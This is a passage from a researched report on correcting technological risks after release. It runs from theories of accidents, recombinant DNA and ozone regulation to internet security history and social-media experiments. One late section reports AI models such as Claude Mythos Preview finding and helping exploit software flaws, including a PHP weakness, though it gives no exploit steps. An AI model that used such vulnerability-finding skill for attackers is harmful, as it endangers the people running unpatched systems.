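Perrow thought experience does not solve this, partly because safety devices add new parts that can fail. In 1966, a metal plate added as a precaution to the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Complexity and tight coupling also require opposite kinds of management. A complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs people who immediately follow a set procedure. Perrow wanted governments to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict genetic engineering, and only improve chemical plants and airlines.

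Perrow's theory is vague about timing, since "sooner or later" could mean ten years or ten thousand. Airlines have become extraordinarily safe while remaining complex, and the theory does not predict how safe such a system can get. It also explains fewer disasters than one might expect. In December 1984 water got into a chemical tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the gas that escaped killed at least 2,000 people. Morone and Woodhouse list ten things that went wrong. Managers had switched off the tank's cooling unit, apparently to save money, the equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and staff ignored the pressure gauges because they often malfunctioned. Perrow later classed Bhopal as a more ordinary failure, even though it looks like a normal accident, because people had known about the faults and had not fixed them.

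### Wildavsky: safety through taking risks

Wildavsky agreed with Perrow that nobody can foresee every accident. Perrow concluded that people should give up the most dangerous systems, while Wildavsky wanted them to rely less on foresight. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasts resilience with anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them, for example by banning a drug. An industry that can develop drugs for new diseases is an example of resilience.

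Wildavsky mainly criticized "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something until they can show it will do no harm. Often they can show this only by trying it, so the rule prevents them from finding out which dangers are real. He also argued that the same thing often brings both danger and safety. A vaccine protects most people and injures a few, and a ban would remove both effects. With the anthropologist Mary Douglas, he had written in 1982 that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who are less used to it. He also thought that richer societies are safer because they can afford better food, housing and sanitation, so a rule that slows economic growth can cause deaths that nobody counts.

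That last argument is right over the long run but weaker for small differences in wealth. In 1974 the economist Victor Fuchs pointed out that people in Nevada smoked and drank more than people in neighbouring Utah and died younger, although they were no poorer.

Wildavsky allowed exceptions. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate any difficulty they could not recover from.

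Wildavsky's exceptions do not settle what to do about a danger that is poorly understood and might make recovery impossible. Poor understanding is a reason to rely on resilience, but resilience does not help if nobody can recover. He needed a way to decide which unproven warnings to act on, and a general preference for resilience does not provide one.

### Morone and Woodhouse: making errors survivable

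Morone and Woodhouse asked why Americans had adopted many dangerous civilian technologies without suffering the disasters experts had predicted. Four features of these hazards should have made trial and error fail. One mistake could expose the whole world to harm. Some damage, such as the extinction of a species, was irreversible. Evidence could take decades to arrive, as it did with the insecticide DDT. There were also too many hazards to watch, including more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use.

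They found that trial and error had nevertheless worked fairly well for pesticides. In the 1870s beekeepers noticed that their bees died when farmers sprayed orchards. Entomologists tested this by enclosing a tree and its bees in a net and spraying the tree, and by the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. In 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples. Britain threatened to stop importing American produce, and exporters reduced the residues. By 1946, two years after DDT was introduced in Sweden, houseflies there had become resistant to it, and such resistance led scientists to look for pesticides that break down faster. Pesticides harmed so many things besides people that somebody usually noticed. But this learning took about a century and could not keep up with thousands of new chemicals.

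Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error works well when people can bear the effects of an error and get understandable evidence of it fairly soon. They also argued that people can often create these conditions where they are missing. If an error could be catastrophic, people can limit the possible damage before they experiment. If evidence is slow to arrive, they can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. If causes are hard to separate, they can run a controlled pilot project.

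*Averting Catastrophe* describes five strategies that together form a procedure. People begin by protecting themselves against the worst outcome, for instance by containing accidents or banning the most dangerous uses. Because they do not know how strict to be, they proceed cautiously and require anyone who wants to go ahead to show that doing so is safe enough. They then test the danger deliberately, learn from whatever goes wrong in practice, and study the most serious risks first. As they learn more, they tighten or relax the original protections.

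### Recombinant DNA

Scientists came closest to following the whole procedure with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic, so Berg cancelled the experiment. In July 1974 a committee of scientists asked researchers to postpone the work that seemed most dangerous, and they did. Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned those rules into detailed guidelines in 1976.

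The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including any that released altered organisms outdoors, and required stronger containment for riskier work. Physical containment included measures such as air locks. For biological containment, researchers had to use bacteria that would probably die if they escaped the laboratory, usually a strain called *E. coli* K-12.

Other researchers tested whether K-12 was as weak as they hoped. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the bacteria, which all died within a few days. Over two years, nobody found K-12 in stool samples from 64 people who worked with it. The NIH also paid scientists to try to create a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made mice ill, and it did so far less often than the virus itself would have. Critics replied that this one combination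 was still a new way to catch the disease, and that some strains of *E. coli* could settle in people taking antibiotics.

From 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research in stages, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment. Members of Congress had proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research in 1977 alone, but none passed. Morone and Woodhouse argue that this dispute ended, while the one over nuclear power continued, because scientists could contain and measure the danger of the DNA research. For example, they could test bacteria by feeding them to volunteers, but could not study reactor accidents by deliberately melting down a few dozen reactors.

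Critics suspected that scientists had united to protect their work once Congress threatened to control it, and pointed out that the NIH was regulating research it also funded. Morone and Woodhouse answer that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest, yet nuclear experts kept disagreeing in public. In the half-century since, no known epidemic has come from this kind of laboratory work. Parson warns that when scientists know very little, a risk assessment can be a ritual and a good outcome can be luck. This seems too harsh for recombinant DNA, because researchers had tested the specific steps an accident would require.

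His warning applies better to experiments that make dangerous influenza viruses more contagious, where the research itself creates the danger. The United States paused funding for such work in 2014, allowed it again in 2017, and in May 2025 ordered another suspension for the most dangerous experiments.

### The ozone layer

Nobody can contain a gas once it has spread through the atmosphere. The ozone layer, high in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The first warning of damage to it concerned supersonic airliners. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from 500 of them could destroy up to half of the ozone. Congress stopped funding the American project that year, although cost and noise were bigger reasons.

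In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs were popular because they don't burn or poison people. Molina and Rowland argued that winds slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The two chemists expected each 1 per cent loss of ozone to cause about 2 per cent more skin cancer.

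Scientists could not check the theory by measuring ozone directly, because its level can vary by as much as 25 per cent from day to day. Most thought they could not recognize a human-caused loss until it reached about 5 per cent, so they tested the steps of the theory separately. Instruments on balloons detected CFCs in the lower stratosphere but only traces higher up, as expected if sunlight was destroying them. In laboratories, ultraviolet lamps split chlorine atoms from CFCs. Within about a year, even the manufacturers accepted this part of the theory.

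The manufacturers still wanted proof of damage before any regulation. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act if it could reasonably anticipate a danger, and in 1978 the agency banned most CFC sprays. It exempted refrigerators because they were harder to do without. Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also banned the sprays, but most European countries did not.

The ban was an inexpensive way to gain time for research, and for a while the results were reassuring. In 1979 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16.5 per cent. By 1983 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. The EPA proposed a limit on total CFC production in 1980 but never imposed one, and CFC use began to rise sharply again in 1983. Morone and Woodhouse, whose account ends in early 1986, thought effective international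 action was unlikely.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as possible errors and scientists were still checking them. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models left out chemical reactions on clouds that form in the extreme cold above the poles.

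Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. At the time, research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole. Governments later agreed to stop nearly all CFC production, by 1996 in rich countries, and created a fund to help poorer ones. Every country has since joined.

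Even so, the damage will take decades to undo, because some CFCs last about a century in the air. If a gas lasts 100 years on average, about 61 per cent of it remains 50 years after the last release (e^(−50/100) ≈ 0.61). In 2023 a United Nations scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and his colleagues, continued growth in CFCs destroyed two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

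This is strong evidence for acting on a well-tested theory before anyone observes the harm. It is also a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts, because the official estimate fell to its lowest level shortly before Farman and his colleagues published their measurements. But CFCs were easier to replace than most dangerous things. About twenty companies made nearly all of them, the largest could profit from selling substitutes, and people could keep using refrigerators. Fossil fuels have none of these advantages, and Morone and Woodhouse found that no government had yet gone beyond research on the greenhouse effect.

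### How safe is safe enough

Morone and Woodhouse admit that their strategies include no rule for when to stop, since one can always add another precaution. They suggest dealing first with large, neglected dangers. They quote estimates that highway safety programmes cost about 140,000 dollars per life saved, while one device for nuclear reactors cost 3 billion dollars per life saved. Moving money from the reactor device to highway safety would save far more people, even if both figures were wrong by a factor of ten.

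Their claim that the United States had avoided catastrophe is also open to question, because it holds for sudden disasters but not for those that kill slowly. They say they are concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people a year, yet they accept estimates that chemicals and pollution cause 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer in 1985, so these estimates imply between 18,000 and 46,000 deaths that year. Many of these came from asbestos and other workplace hazards.

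### Whether organisations learn from near misses

An organisation learns from experience more easily if it can learn from its near misses. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. On a carrier, crews launch and land jets in quick succession, close to fuel and weapons. The researchers found that people trained constantly and that several of them checked every important task. In an emergency, authority passed from senior officers to whoever understood the problem best. These findings were an answer to Perrow, who had doubted that one organisation could combine strict procedures with improvisation.

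Their colleague Karl Weick described a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His commanders sent all airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until somebody found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to commend him for admitting the mistake.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested this "high-reliability" theory against Perrow's by studying American nuclear forces. They had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, which made them a favourable case for high-reliability theory. But he found many near misses, including false alarms and mishandled weapons, and gave four reasons why the military learned too little from them. A near miss is ambiguous, so officers can treat it as proof that the safeguards work. Investigators may belong to the organisation that their findings would embarrass. Junior staff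 hide errors to avoid punishment. Secrecy stops one unit's lessons from reaching others.

La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed any organisation could avoid accidents for ever. They had described how a few unusual organisations behaved, without prescribing a method for others. Their reply brings the two sides closer but makes their theories hard to test, since both are consistent with a long safe record that ends in an accident.

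Experiments since then mostly support Sagan's worry about ambiguity. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. They rated a manager whose mission survived only by luck about as highly as one whose mission went smoothly, and well above one who made the same decisions but whose mission failed.

The American space agency, NASA, has both succeeded and failed at learning from mistakes. Since 1976 it has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own errors. Reporting usually protects them from a penalty, and they have sent in about two million reports. But NASA's own managers saw foam break off and hit the space shuttle on flight after flight, and came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 damage from a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* and killed its seven astronauts.

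Organisations can therefore learn from near misses, but not automatically. They learn more easily when people can report their errors without fear and repeat the same task often enough to see a pattern. Airlines have far more chances to see one than governments managing nuclear crises, because planes land millions of times a year and nuclear crises are rare.

### Parson: knowledge and control

Collingridge expected knowledge to increase while control declined. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the two separately, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Parson uses this to explain why people have managed three types of risk fairly well and three types badly.

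| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: new technology, familiar kind of harm | Good | Often late, but catches up | Air pollution from new engines |
| Easier: complex systems with precaution built in | Limited, because serious failures are rare | Strong, because a few skilled organisations run them | Reactors, airlines |
| Easier: scientific research | Very poor | Strong, through funding and a small community | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
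| Harder: newly discovered kind of harm | Disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | CFCs, DDT |
| Harder: harm that depends on how people respond | Poor until many people use the technology | Weak, because rules must reach individual behaviour | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
| Harder: loosely defined technologies | Varies with each use | Weak, because rules cover too much or too little | Synthetic biology, artificial intelligence |

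The table helps explain why reactors and airlines have been safer than Perrow's theory might suggest. Engineers could not calculate the risks reliably, but a small number of competent operators could add backups everywhere, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle.

A technology can also move from an easier type to a harder one. When Berg cancelled his experiment, a few well-funded laboratories did nearly all such work, and a letter in two journals was enough to stop the work. In 2016 Parson described gene-editing kits that sold for about 200 dollars and that hobbyists could use at home. Scientists understood the field much better by then, but the old means of control no longer reached everyone who could do the work.

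For the harder types, Parson proposes that governments impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, and adjust them as evidence arrives. This resembles what the NIH did with recombinant DNA. But he wants technical experts to have more authority to decide what the rules cover, and he concedes that this would make regulation less democratic. He also chose his six types by looking back at how cases had turned out. The types describe the past well, but nobody has tested whether they predict which new risks will be hard to manage.

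### Conditions for correction after release

These authors disagree about how often people can rely on correcting a technology after its release. Between them, they suggest that it should work when:

- The damage from an error is bearable, or somebody has limited it in advance, and clear evidence of the error arrives soon. Both conditions come from Morone and Woodhouse.
- People can still change the technology at a reasonable cost when that evidence arrives, as Collingridge advised.
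- Operators can understand a failure while it is happening and have time to stop it. Perrow's complex, tightly coupled systems fail this condition.
- Society has skills and money to spare for dangers that nobody predicted, as Wildavsky wanted.
- Staff can report near misses without punishment, and outsiders can check the response. Sagan found both missing in the nuclear forces.
- Where knowledge is poor, a few competent organisations control the technology, which is how Parson explains the safety of reactors and airlines.

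## The internet from 1988: repaired in use, with harms that are hard to trace

Software should suit iterative harm reduction better than almost any other technology, because a programmer can fix a fault once and send the fix to millions of machines the same day. Engineers have repaired the internet this way since 1988, and it has survived every attack so far. They have had much less success against fraud, which works by deceiving people, and against the possible harms of social media, which nobody can trace to a faulty line of code.

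### A network for colleagues

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. In 1981 the ARPANET connected about 200 computers, mostly at universities and laboratories whose staff knew one another. David Clark, one of the internet's chief designers, listed its original goals in a 1988 paper. The internet had to keep working when parts of it failed and connect many different kinds of network. The list did not include security, and accountability for who used what came last.

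The designers knew that some people were untrustworthy, but expected to keep them off the network. Strong encryption was slow on the computers of the 1970s, and governments kept much of the research on it secret. The designers also let anyone with a connected machine run a new program without permission. This allowed Tim Berners-Lee to add the web later, but it also meant the network would carry harmful programs as readily as useful ones.

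Changing the network was easy while it was small. On 1 January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to switch to a new set of communication rules on the same day. Engineers published a replacement for part of those rules in 1998, but it still carries only about half of the traffic that reaches Google. This is a strong example of Collingridge's point that a technology becomes harder to control as its use spreads.

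On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. He apparently meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself so often that infected machines slowed almost to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though nobody counted the infected machines. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and worked out fixes within about a day. Some sites that needed the fixes could not receive them because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

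Later that month the Defense Department paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the first of its kind. People could now report a flaw to one office, which told the manufacturer and warned users once there was a fix. CERT received 6 incident reports in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003, then stopped publishing the count because attacks had become so common.

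CERT could not make manufacturers fix flaws quickly. From 1993, frustrated researchers published flaws on a mailing list to embarrass companies into fixing them, but this also revealed the flaws to attackers. The industry eventually settled on a compromise in which the finder usually gives the manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

### The worms of 2001 to 2003

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in a day, doubling every 37 minutes. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and reached more than 90 per cent of those it could infect within ten minutes. Six doublings took Slammer 51 seconds, whereas harm in the example at the start of this report doubled six times during a three-year delay.

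Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, concluded that people could not respond to the worm in time. Slammer's traffic clogged networks, put cash machines out of action and delayed flights. It also infected computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The outage did no harm because the reactor was already shut down for repairs to its corroded lid.

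Slammer carried no instructions to damage the machines it infected. Nicholas Weaver, who helped to analyse it, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased hard drives. The internet therefore survived that day partly because the attackers chose not to do this.

Microsoft had released a patch, a small correction to the software, six months before Slammer appeared. Some specialists said many machines were still unprotected because the patch was complicated to install, according to New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet*. Other worms also infected machines that lacked an available patch, including WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded money.

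| Worm | Date | Time since the patch was released | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | 1 month | 359,000 |
| Slammer | January 2003 | 6 months | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | August 2003 | 26 days | At least 8 million |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | 59 days | Over 200,000 |

Each time, engineers had already fixed the fault, but too few people had adopted the fix. A patch can even increase the risk to those who do not install it, because attackers study it to learn what it corrects.

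### How software became harder to attack

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. Programmers stopped adding to Windows for about two months and searched the existing code for flaws. From October 2003 the company released most of its patches on one fixed day each month, so customers could plan for them. In 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates, which removed much of the work that had kept them from patching.

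Companies also began paying outsiders to report flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered the first of these "bug bounties" in 1995. In 2016 the Pentagon invited 1,400 hackers to test its public websites, and they found 138 flaws for a total of about $150,000. Google paid almost $12 million in bounties in 2024.

Automated testing began around the time of the Morris worm. In 1988 Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin noticed that noise on his telephone line was crashing programs, so he had students feed random characters to standard software. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze. Google has run a much more refined version of this test on free software since 2016, and by 2025 the testing had helped programmers fix more than 13,000 security flaws.

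Encryption spread across the web once it became free and easy to set up. A website needs a certificate to prove its identity, and before 2015 its owner usually had to buy one and install it by hand. That year a charity called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away and automating the installation. According to Google, between 30 and 45 per cent of page visits in its Chrome browser used encryption in 2015, and at least 95 per cent did by about 2020.

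It is harder to measure how much safer all this made people. Microsoft counted 119 flaws disclosed in Windows XP during its first year and 66 in Vista, the next version. But the number of flaws published each year across all software has risen from about 1,500 in 2003 to more than 93,000 so far in 2026, because there is more software and more people are searching it. The price of a break-in may be a better guide. In 2015 a broker offered a million dollars for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and in 2024 another offered between five and seven million. Demand has also grown, but the increase in price suggests that this kind of attack has become much harder.

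### Slow patches and a faulty update

WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017 and forced the health service to cancel thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher, stopped it by registering a web address he found in its code, though he did not know beforehand that this would work.

The following month Russian military hackers released NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it had no working way to unlock them. The hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than 10 billion dollars. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It had lost nearly every copy of the records that controlled access to its network, and recovered them from one server in Ghana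 that a power cut had disconnected.

In July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software updates itself constantly, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Insurance analysts estimated that the largest American companies lost 5.4 billion dollars. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines first.

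Slow updates leave people exposed to attacks like Slammer, while instant updates can make millions of machines fail from a single cause, as supposedly independent safety systems did in the cable fire at Browns Ferry. Releasing an update to 1 per cent of machines, waiting an hour and then continuing would avoid most of both dangers.

Ransomware persists largely because organisations neglect protections they already know about. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter a system at Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. The system did not require a second proof of identity. The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom, and the attack exposed the records of about 190 million people.

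### What Americans report losing

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, reported that this was 26 per cent more than the year before, and that losses among people over 60 rose by about 60 per cent. The FBI received just over a million complaints, compared with 288,000 in 2015.

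Fraud accounted for almost 85 per cent of the losses. It includes fake investments, false romances and emails that trick a company into paying the wrong account. A patch does little to stop someone from willingly sending money to a criminal. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reported that the FBI also counted complaints involving AI for the first time. There were 22,364, and they accounted for almost 893 million dollars, or about 4 per cent of all losses. Victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI, so the true share could be quite different.

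These figures cover only the complaints people chose to file. Many victims are ashamed, and companies often prefer to keep an attack quiet. For 2024, the FBI recorded about 12.5 million dollars in ransomware losses, little more than half of what Change Healthcare's owner paid in one ransom. True losses are almost certainly higher than the totals, but the trend is harder to interpret because some of the increase may come from more victims reporting.

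### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Project Glasswing, as the effort was called, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar models. Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

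Outsiders agree that Mythos Preview is capable but disagree about whether it is exceptional. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

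Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Independent security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated as serious. Of those checked, about 91 per cent were real flaws and 62 per cent were serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent.

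The table shows how far fixes have fallen behind discoveries in these projects. The number of fixes for May comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), and the later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Recorded as fixed | Findings for each fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 237 |
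| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 129 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 175 |

These counts probably understate the repairs. Programmers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In September, one of Anthropic's web pages reported 421 fixes while the company's detailed ledger listed 202. Most findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them, because people must first check that each one is real. Even so, between September and November the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

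People cause most of the delay. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Careless reports add to their work. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Companies that own their code have patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

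Money can also help, at least for paying customers. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat say they have committed 5 billion dollars and 20,000 engineers to repairing open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Customers receive fixes for the old versions they still run, while everyone else waits for the public release. The companies have not named the software or given the severity of the flaws, as Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't judge what the effort has achieved.

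VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. It took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders were fixing the worst flaws first, and attackers may be using others without being detected.

### Ten weeks to repair PHP

A weakness in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose language is known, was a harder test in October 2026. A security audit had found early signs of the weakness in 2024, but the maintainers did not think it urgent and argued about how to fix it without breaking other software. PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

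In August 2026 researchers at the company Calif, working partly with OpenAI's models, showed that an attacker could use such weaknesses to take over a server. Researchers at another company, Wiz, used AI to find the same flaws independently, eight days after Calif first reported one of them. One of the researchers said that no attacker could previously have used the weakness, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Programmers have put up with old faults because exploiting them took too much effort. If AI makes exploiting them easy, many may become dangerous at about the same time.

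Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and the PHP team released its patches 71 days later, on 21 October, according to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That seems to be true, but *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches were released. Within a day or so there had been millions of attempts, and Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

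Within five days of the patches' release, researchers had confirmed the first successful attack, on a decoy server one of them had set up to attract intruders, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, was among those who checked it. Nobody has reported a disaster on the scale of NotPetya, but 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supports. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation, stresses that a flaw remains a risk wherever the old software is still running.

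AI has therefore sped up finding flaws enormously but repairing them only somewhat, and the fixes still depend on millions of people to install them, many of whom may not know they run PHP. Anthropic expects software to become far safer eventually, after a risky period. This is plausible, but the evidence so far covers only a few months.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States government took precautions against encryption. It feared that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use codes it could not break, so it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Most software sold abroad was limited to 40-bit keys. There are 2^40 such keys, or about a trillion, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying possible keys, using idle time on about 120 computers. Searching for one of the 128-bit keys available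 to Americans would have taken 2^88 times as long.

In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies held a copy of every key. The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in its design in 1994, and few people bought it. Also in 1993, the government began a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free encryption program that spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. Federal judges held that computer code can count as protected speech, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses this history as a warning about controls on AI.

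The controls did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the deliberately weakened encryption, so attackers could trick a browser into using it and then read the traffic. Meanwhile, online shopping and banking had come to rely on strong encryption. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

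The government's fears were reasonable, since criminals do hide behind encryption and ransomware depends on it. Police forces still ask for access to encrypted data, and in 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encrypted storage from Britain after the government there secretly demanded access. But the misuse proved tolerable, and almost everyone needed the protection. There was also no single point at which governments could control encryption, because anyone could copy a program or print its code in a book. The case is good evidence against restricting a technology with those features, but much weaker evidence about one that could kill many people in a single misuse.

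### Social media and attribution

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message because it removed some offensive posts and so behaved like a publisher. A rival that removed nothing had escaped liability four years earlier. The two rulings gave online services a reason to leave offensive posts up, which Congress removed in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under this law a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, even if it removes some of their posts.

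Without Section 230, companies could hardly have hosted billions of messages from strangers. But judges interpreted it broadly and dismissed many lawsuits before the companies had to hand over internal documents. This weakened one of the usual ways injured customers force a company to examine its product.

Researchers have instead run experiments. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for several weeks. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and others worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to change what tens of thousands of people saw on them before the 2020 American election. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues used a browser add-on to reorder posts on X without X's help. The table gives effects on wellbeing in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ.

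| Experiment | Participants | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott, 2018 | About 1,700 | No Facebook for 4 weeks | Wellbeing up 0.09; views on political issues less polarised |
| Allcott, 2020 | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | No use for 6 weeks | Emotional state up 0.06 and 0.04; little or no change in polarisation |
| Guess, 2020 | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Newest posts first for 3 months | Less time on the platforms; no clear change in polarisation |
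| Nyhan, 2020 | 23,377 on Facebook | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources for 3 months | No clear change in polarisation |
| Piccardi, 2024 | 1,256 on X | Hostile political posts moved up or down for 10 days | Feelings about the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100 |

An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a typical person from 50th to about 54th in a line of 100 people ordered from least to most happy. Effects this small are hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group, or about 4,400 for an effect of 0.06. By comparison, a few dozen cases were enough to reveal the harm done by thalidomide.

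A small average effect can also hide serious harm. If a platform had no effect on 97 users out of 100 and left the other three worse off by two standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations. With three billion users, 90 million people would be badly affected. Researchers cannot use the experiments to distinguish this from a slight effect on everyone unless they know in advance which users to look at.

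The experiments also changed the experience of individuals while everyone else carried on as before. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues reported that American students wanted an average of 59 dollars to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students kept using it. They would have paid 28 dollars for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up together. Many people apparently use TikTok because others do and would prefer that nobody did. Critics of the 2020 experiments also noted that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary feed used for comparison may have been unusually mild.

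### The disagreement over teenagers

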